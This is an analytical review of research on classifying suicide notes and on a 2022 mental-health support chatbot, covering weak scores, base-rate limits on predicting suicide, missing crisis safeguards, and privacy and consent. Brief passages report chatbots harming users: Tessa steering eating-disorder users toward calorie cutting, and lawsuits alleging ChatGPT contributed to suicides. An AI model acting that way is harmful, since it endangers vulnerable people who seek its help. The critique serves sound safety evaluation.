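L_PB and L_TB measure the errors on perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness, and α and β set their relative importance. L_Diff measures how far apart the two summaries are, so the model learns to make them similar. The team set the input to 13 sentences per note and 15 words per English sentence, the averages for the collection, so the sentence network would normally miss the end of a longer note. Scores generally rose when the team gave the model more sentences.

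#### What the scores mean

The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage. The first row is calculated from the numbers of notes, assuming that F1 is averaged over "present" and "absent".

| Method | Burden, English | Belonging, English | Burden, code-mixed | Belonging, code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 45.9 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Best competing model | 51.16 | 53.56 | 48.93 | 51.09 |
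| Full model without time labels | 51.63 | 48.00 | 49.37 | 47.02 |
| Full model without emotion labels | 53.33 | 52.43 | 50.03 | 47.01 |
| Full model | 54.02 | 56.64 | 51.27 | 55.21 |

For perceived burdensomeness, always answering "absent" is right for 309 of the 364 notes. Its F1 is 91.8% for "absent" and 0% for "present", an average of 45.9%. Guessing randomly in proportion to how often each label occurs scores about 50%. In English, the full model beats always answering "absent" by about 8 points, but beats random guessing by only 4. In code-mixed text, it beats random guessing by barely more than a point.

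The paper does not report how many notes the model got right, but an invented example shows what a score of 54 can mean. Suppose a classifier marks 60 notes as showing perceived burdensomeness, is right about 13 of them, and misses 42 other notes that do show it. Its macro-F1 would be 54.0%. If it had picked 60 notes at random, it would have been right about 9 of them.

Even these scores depend on emotion and time labels that people had already added to every sentence, which a working system would not have. Without the time labels, the English score for thwarted belongingness falls from 56.64% to 48.00%, below the 52.02% that BERT achieved without any such labels. Before the system could analyse a new note, a person or another model would have to label each sentence. The 2020 ensemble got the emotion wrong in about four sentences out of ten, so predicted labels would probably lower the scores.

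Predicting the time labels may be harder than the team's earlier work suggested. *Deep cascaded* took these labels from a classifier trained on tweets, which agreed well with people on a sample of 300 sentences (kappa 0.84). But the classifier labelled only 792 sentences "present", while the annotators for *Am I No Good?* gave that label to 2,035. So at least 1,243 sentences, a quarter of the total, have different labels in the two papers. The annotators may have used a different definition, or the sample may have been unrepresentative.

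### From suicide notes to suicide risk

Ghosh and colleagues hoped that CEASE would help prevent suicide. They suggested that clinicians could compare the emotions in suicide notes with those in texts by patients or people online, and that identifying people at risk early could allow someone to intervene. In *Am I No Good?* they also proposed adding such systems to mental-health apps. But no model in these experiments had to distinguish people who later died by suicide from people who did not.

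Every writer in the collection died, so the notes can give a rough idea of how often people who die by suicide write about being a burden, but not of how often everyone else does. An estimate of risk needs both. *Am I No Good?* gives a worldwide suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people in 2019. Suppose that 15% of people who die by suicide write about being a burden beforehand, as in the labelled notes, and that 1% of everyone else does too (an invented figure). Among 100,000 people, about 1,000 would write about being a burden, and only one or two of them would die by suicide that year. Even a perfect detector of perceived burdensomeness would therefore be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged if it were used to predict suicide.

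*EM-PERSONA* includes a small comparison of the notes' vocabulary with that of posts about personality on public forums, though it was not a test of risk. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the similarity was above 0.4 for 113 notes and above 0.6 for 12. The authors found this alarming, but it could equally mean that people who are not suicidal often use the same words, in which case vocabulary alone would produce many false alarms.

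Researchers who study living people can include a comparison group. Lho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, studied psychiatric patients in Seoul who had completed unfinished sentences about themselves and their relationships. A questionnaire about suicidal thoughts placed 412 patients in a high-risk group and 470 in a low-risk group. GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, identified the right group 73.4% of the time from the sentences about how patients saw themselves, without worked examples. Always answering "low risk" would have been right 53.3% of the time.

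This is much better evidence about risk than any score on suicide notes, but it doesn't show that a model can predict suicide. The questionnaire asked about the previous week, and the study did not follow patients afterward. Patients also had to complete 50 sentences so that a model could approximate the result of a 19-question form. The method would be most useful for people who hide suicidal thoughts when asked directly, but a study that treats their answers as correct cannot show whether the method identifies them.

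Everyday writing is even harder to classify, because so little of it concerns suicide. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected more than six million messages, searches and other entries from teenagers at elevated risk. In a hand-labelled sample, only 0.44% of entries were related to suicide. A specially designed word list found 86% of these, with a precision of 0.57. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, found the same share with a precision of 0.36. Newer models may well do better, but false alarms are hard to avoid when so few entries concern suicide.

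Staff then read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged from one group of 208 teenagers. Just over half were related to suicide, and about a fifth of those were jokes or exaggerations. Only an estimated 14.5% of the suicide-related entries, or roughly 8 in every 100 flagged entries, expressed the writer's own current and sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The odds that any given entry would be flagged were only about a third higher for teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

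*In their own words*, a set of case studies, examined what teenagers typed on their phones before going to hospital for suicide-related reasons. Automated methods worked well on clear warning signs within a single entry but were ineffective at recognising problems that emerged over many entries, such as conflict with friends or family, which can be a source of thwarted belongingness.

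## What cautions did the papers raise, and do their safeguards answer them?

Saha and colleagues did not want their assistant to replace professionals, diagnose anyone or give medical advice. They also warned that a well-meant reply can backfire and lead to self-harm, possibly death, and wrote that steps to reduce this risk were appropriate.

### Is a wrong label "perfectly benign"?

In the same ethical statement, the authors argue that the classifier's mistakes are harmless. They write that the label is meant to help the generator learn how to reply, not to diagnose the seeker. If the classifier picks the wrong disorder, the seeker still receives comfort and encouragement, which they call "perfectly benign".

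They are partly right. A wrong label inside a program does less damage than a doctor's wrong diagnosis, because nobody prescribes treatment based on it. The label also had little effect on the assistant's scores, so a wrong one may often change the reply very little.

But the argument conflicts with the team's reason for building a classifier. They explain in their introduction that people with different disorders need different support. An anxious person needs help to stop avoiding things and to see that a feared outcome doesn't happen, while a depressed person needs help to feel pleasure or energy again. If that is true, a wrong label can lead the assistant to pursue the wrong goal, and the label was wrong about half the time after a seeker's first message. Wrong labels would be harmless if the label made no difference to the reply, but then the assistant wouldn't need it.

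Comfort can be the wrong response even when the label is correct. Some people with OCD repeatedly ask for reassurance. Each reassuring answer relieves them briefly but strengthens the urge to ask again, so therapists usually try not to give one. The sentiment reward was the same for all four disorders, so training favoured reassuring replies for OCD too.

The greatest danger is to someone in a crisis. A person who writes about planning to die tonight needs direct questions about their safety and quick contact with someone who can help. The reply "Be strong" could make that person feel misunderstood or delay a call for help. Saha and colleagues expected the assistant to comfort people "at the time of crisis", but they describe no way of recognising such a message, handing the conversation to a person or showing a helpline number. They cite other researchers who had trained a classifier to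 sort forum posts by severity, with "crisis" as the top level. A similar classifier could have checked each message before the generator answered it. It would have raised false alarms, but these would do little harm if the program responded by showing a helpline number.

The researchers did take precautions with the training data. The psychiatrist who helped write the rules also checked samples of the rewritten conversations and gave the crowd-workers feedback. Each crowd-worker studied ten examples, joined an hour-long call and rewrote 20 trial conversations. The team let one of them go after this training, then checked everyone's work at least twice more. The rules kept suggestions to see a doctor, so the assistant learned to make them. The researchers call the work a preliminary step and do not report releasing the assistant to the public, which makes the missing handover less serious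 than it would be in a product.

All these checks apply to the model's training text, but the model can still produce sentences that nobody has checked, such as the one about "voices". The raters did not score the assistant's replies for safety, and no support seekers tried it. The safeguards therefore reduce the risk of bad medical advice but do little about the danger that the researchers considered potentially lethal.

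### Evidence from other chatbots

Saha and colleagues distinguish their assistant from Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy, because theirs offers no therapy. The claim for Woebot was bolder, but it also had better evidence. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes a study comparing college students who used Woebot for two weeks with students who received only information. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, by about 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

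Later studies found a similar pattern. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the comparison group. The benefit varied considerably between studies. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants showed almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). A chatbot that helps with one disorder may therefore do little for another, which is a further reason to think that labeling the disorder correctly may matter.

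Individual trials can look more impressive than they are. In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety*, researchers in Hong Kong randomly assigned 124 people to a chatbot or a nurse hotline. In the chatbot group, average scores fell from 5.13 to 3.68 on a 27-point depression scale and from 4.74 to 3.4 on a 21-point anxiety scale. Both changes were statistically significant, but the trial had no untreated group, so some people might have improved anyway. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, but only 41 in the hotline group did. On both scales, 5 is the usual threshold for mild symptoms, so the average participant was barely unwell at the start. The results are encouraging for people with mild distress, but they provide almost no evidence about people in a crisis.

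Tests on more serious problems are less reassuring. In *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) collected 625 real requests for help in Bangla from Facebook, a television programme and student questionnaires. Two licensed psychologists answered 188 of them, and three commercial language models answered the other 437. The models had examples of the psychologists' answers and instructions to recommend professional help in severe cases. Another model, Grok 4, scored every answer out of 5 for emotional sensitivity, cultural fit, clarity and ethical soundness. The table gives the average of the four scores for some categories.

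| Problem | Psychologists | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 4.60 | 4.23 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Depression | 4.70 | 4.13 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Sexual abuse | 4.80 | 3.73 | 3.98 | 4.13 |
| Self-destructive thoughts | 4.88 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.98 |

The psychologists scored highest on self-destructive thoughts, where all three models scored lowest. Every model's average in this category was below 4, the minimum Faria and colleagues required to accept an answer without changes. The comparison favours the psychologists somewhat, because they answered different requests and had revised their answers together. Stronger models were also available by 2026. Still, all three models did worst with the people at greatest risk, even though they were far more capable than the small DialoGPT.

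A chatbot can also cause harm by doing something its designers never intended. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association launched in 2023 to support people with eating disorders. Tessa instead steered users towards cutting calories and monitoring their weight. Several users found this harmful, and Tessa eventually went offline. Ting and colleagues distinguish the role designers prescribe for a chatbot from the role it actually plays. Saha and colleagues stated that their assistant would not diagnose or treat anyone, but this describes only the prescribed role. They would have needed a trial to find out what role it actually played.

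Ting and colleagues also compared supportive conversations from 13 datasets. Human supporters changed the kind of support they gave from one turn to the next 62% of the time, compared with 36% for AI supporters talking to people. The conversations came from different settings, so the comparison is not clean. The difference still suggests a weakness in an assistant whose training rewards encouragement in every turn, because a human helper may need to stop encouraging and ask a question or give a direct instruction.

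Researchers can test for harm before a general release. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, they randomly assigned 160 US adults to use either a version of Woebot with generative AI or a rule-based one for two weeks. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a trial of another CBT app with 540 US adults, included adverse events among its outcomes. Saha's team would have learned more about safety from a much smaller supervised study than from any of their automatic scores.

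General-purpose chatbots have since made the issue more urgent. Fast Company Middle East's *Does AI have a role to play in mental health treatment?* reports seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides or mental-health breakdowns. ChatGPT is a very different system, but the lawsuits concern the same danger that Saha and colleagues raised.

In *Turning to a chatbot before a therapist?*, Ramesh (2026) interviewed a psychologist and a psychiatrist in Bengaluru, India, who both said that a chatbot can be an easier first step for people who are stressed or lonely. The psychologist, Reshmithaa Nair, warned that it may miss signs of severe depression, psychosis or trauma-related disorders. These are two experts' opinions, without data on how often such failures occur. But the 2022 team designed its assistant for four conditions, including depression and PTSD, so Nair's warning applies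 to many of its intended users.

### Consent and copyright

The people who supplied the training data faced a different risk, the loss of their privacy. Saha and colleagues used only public PsychCentral discussions and no profile information. They removed personal details by hand before the crowd-workers saw the text, and the crowd-workers promised not to share the data or contact or identify anyone. Saha and colleagues do not report asking forum members for consent or seeking approval from an ethics board.

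Reusing public posts this way was common in the field, and asking thousands of anonymous members for permission would have been difficult. But those members had written to get help from people with similar troubles, and many would not have expected their messages to train a program. The team held the assistant to a stricter standard, forbidding it to tell one seeker about another because its conversations were supposed to be confidential.

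Removing names also gives limited protection when the original posts are online. The team rewrote many of the helpers' comments, but the main change it describes making to the seekers' messages was removing references to the group, for example by turning "does anyone here go through" into "do you go through". Much of a seeker's wording probably survived, so anyone with the dataset could search for a distinctive sentence and perhaps find the original thread and username. Paraphrasing the messages would have made them harder to trace but somewhat less realistic.

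The team asked an intellectual-property lawyer about data use and privacy, but the opinion they quote deals only with copyright. The lawyer cited the US fair-use exception and a similar Indian exception for private or personal use, including research. The lawyer also relied on PsychCentral's terms, which allowed a user to download one copy of any content to a single computer for "personal, private, non-commercial use", and concluded that research might qualify if it met that description.

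The project was apparently non-commercial but is hard to call personal or private, because the team copied 10,000 threads, gave them to hired workers and created a dataset to help other researchers. The copying may still have been lawful, since US fair use depends on several factors and a research purpose usually helps, but the site's terms are weak support for it. Even if copyright law allowed the copying, that would not mean that the people who wrote the posts had agreed to this use or that the dataset protected their privacy.

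### Privacy after death

The writers of suicide notes could not consent, and their relatives and the people they mention may still be alive. The 2020 CEASE paper has no ethics section, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report consulting any families. They did take some care over the annotators, who had to be at least 25, mentally healthy, willing to read such material and unconnected to the dead.

Many of the notes were easy to trace from the start. Of the 138 notes in Etkind's book, 100 had named authors, and the notes from the internet included some by famous people such as Virginia Woolf. The team replaced the names of people, places and organisations with tags, which gives private individuals some protection. But one sentence printed in the paper still contains the first name of the person the writer accuses. The paper also lists the web pages the notes came from, and some of the addresses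 include the full names of teenagers who had died. The notes had already appeared in the press, but the team made them easier to find and gave them a new use.

The team released the CEASE-v2.0 sentences in shuffled order so that readers could not reconstruct the notes. Researchers could request the identifiers that link each sentence to its note, which the team needed for *Am I No Good?*, an analysis of whole notes. This was a sensible compromise, but shuffling protects unknown writers better than famous ones, whose sentences are easier to look up. It also works only if the team controls access to the identifiers.

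By 2022 the formal safeguards were stronger. *Am I No Good?* reports that the ethics board at the researchers' institution approved the study, and that they planned to share the code and data under an agreement. Its ethical statement covers copyright and access to the data but not the use of the detector. The paper also doesn't discuss who would see the result if a health app used the detector, or what would happen to a person wrongly flagged as at risk. Given how weak the detector was, those questions matter at least as much as access to the notes.

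The funding for CEASE raises another question about its use. Ghosh and colleagues thank a project to develop a digital forensic centre for C-DAC, an Indian government computing organisation, with support from the national IT ministry and the state of Bihar. They do not explain how the collection relates to forensics. One possible use is to help investigators decide whether a note is genuine, which other researchers they cite had studied. That could be legitimate, but a mistake could mislead a police inquiry, and CEASE was built to label emotions, not to test whether notes are genuine. The paper gives no evidence that investigators used it.

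### What Bhattacharyya said in public

Two abstracts for Bhattacharyya's talks deal directly with mental health, and both are more optimistic than the papers. The abstract for a September 2022 talk, published by the University of South Carolina (2022), describes mental health as a subject that society hides, with "hazardous consequences". It presents language technology as a way to monitor distress and offer "positivity and hope". The other abstract, in Oxford e-Research Centre's *Natural Language Processing and Mental Health*, describes generating reassuring statements that "can pull a person from the brink of taking extreme steps".

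That is a much stronger claim than the 2022 paper makes, and it concerns people for whom the assistant had no specific safeguards. The paper did not test whether a reply could prevent suicide. Neither abstract includes a caution, though he may well have discussed the risks in the talks, since abstracts are short and meant to attract an audience. The warnings about self-harm, diagnosis and privacy are known only from papers he wrote with others.

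His other public remarks were mainly about language. In an interview for Analytics India Magazine's *Prof Pushpak Bhattacharyya appointed as the chairman of the national committee*, he said he had worked on emotion and sentiment since his master's degree, but he did not discuss mental-health care.

Bhattacharyya had a more prominent role in responsible AI as chairman of a committee that the Reserve Bank of India set up in December 2024. The bank published the committee's report in August 2025, according to its announcement, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025). The report has seven principles and 26 recommendations, all for the financial sector. According to FinTech BizNews' *7 Sutras For AI Adoption In Financial Sector* (2025), the committee wanted AI to defer to human judgment and customers to know when they are dealing with AI. It also recommended human oversight of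 riskier autonomous systems, deliberate attempts before and after release to make systems fail, fallback procedures and a way to report incidents.

Several of these measures, especially human oversight and a fallback for cases the program cannot handle, would have addressed gaps in the 2022 assistant. But the committee had eight members and wrote for banks and other financial firms, so its recommendations are not evidence of what Bhattacharyya would have required of a mental-health chatbot.
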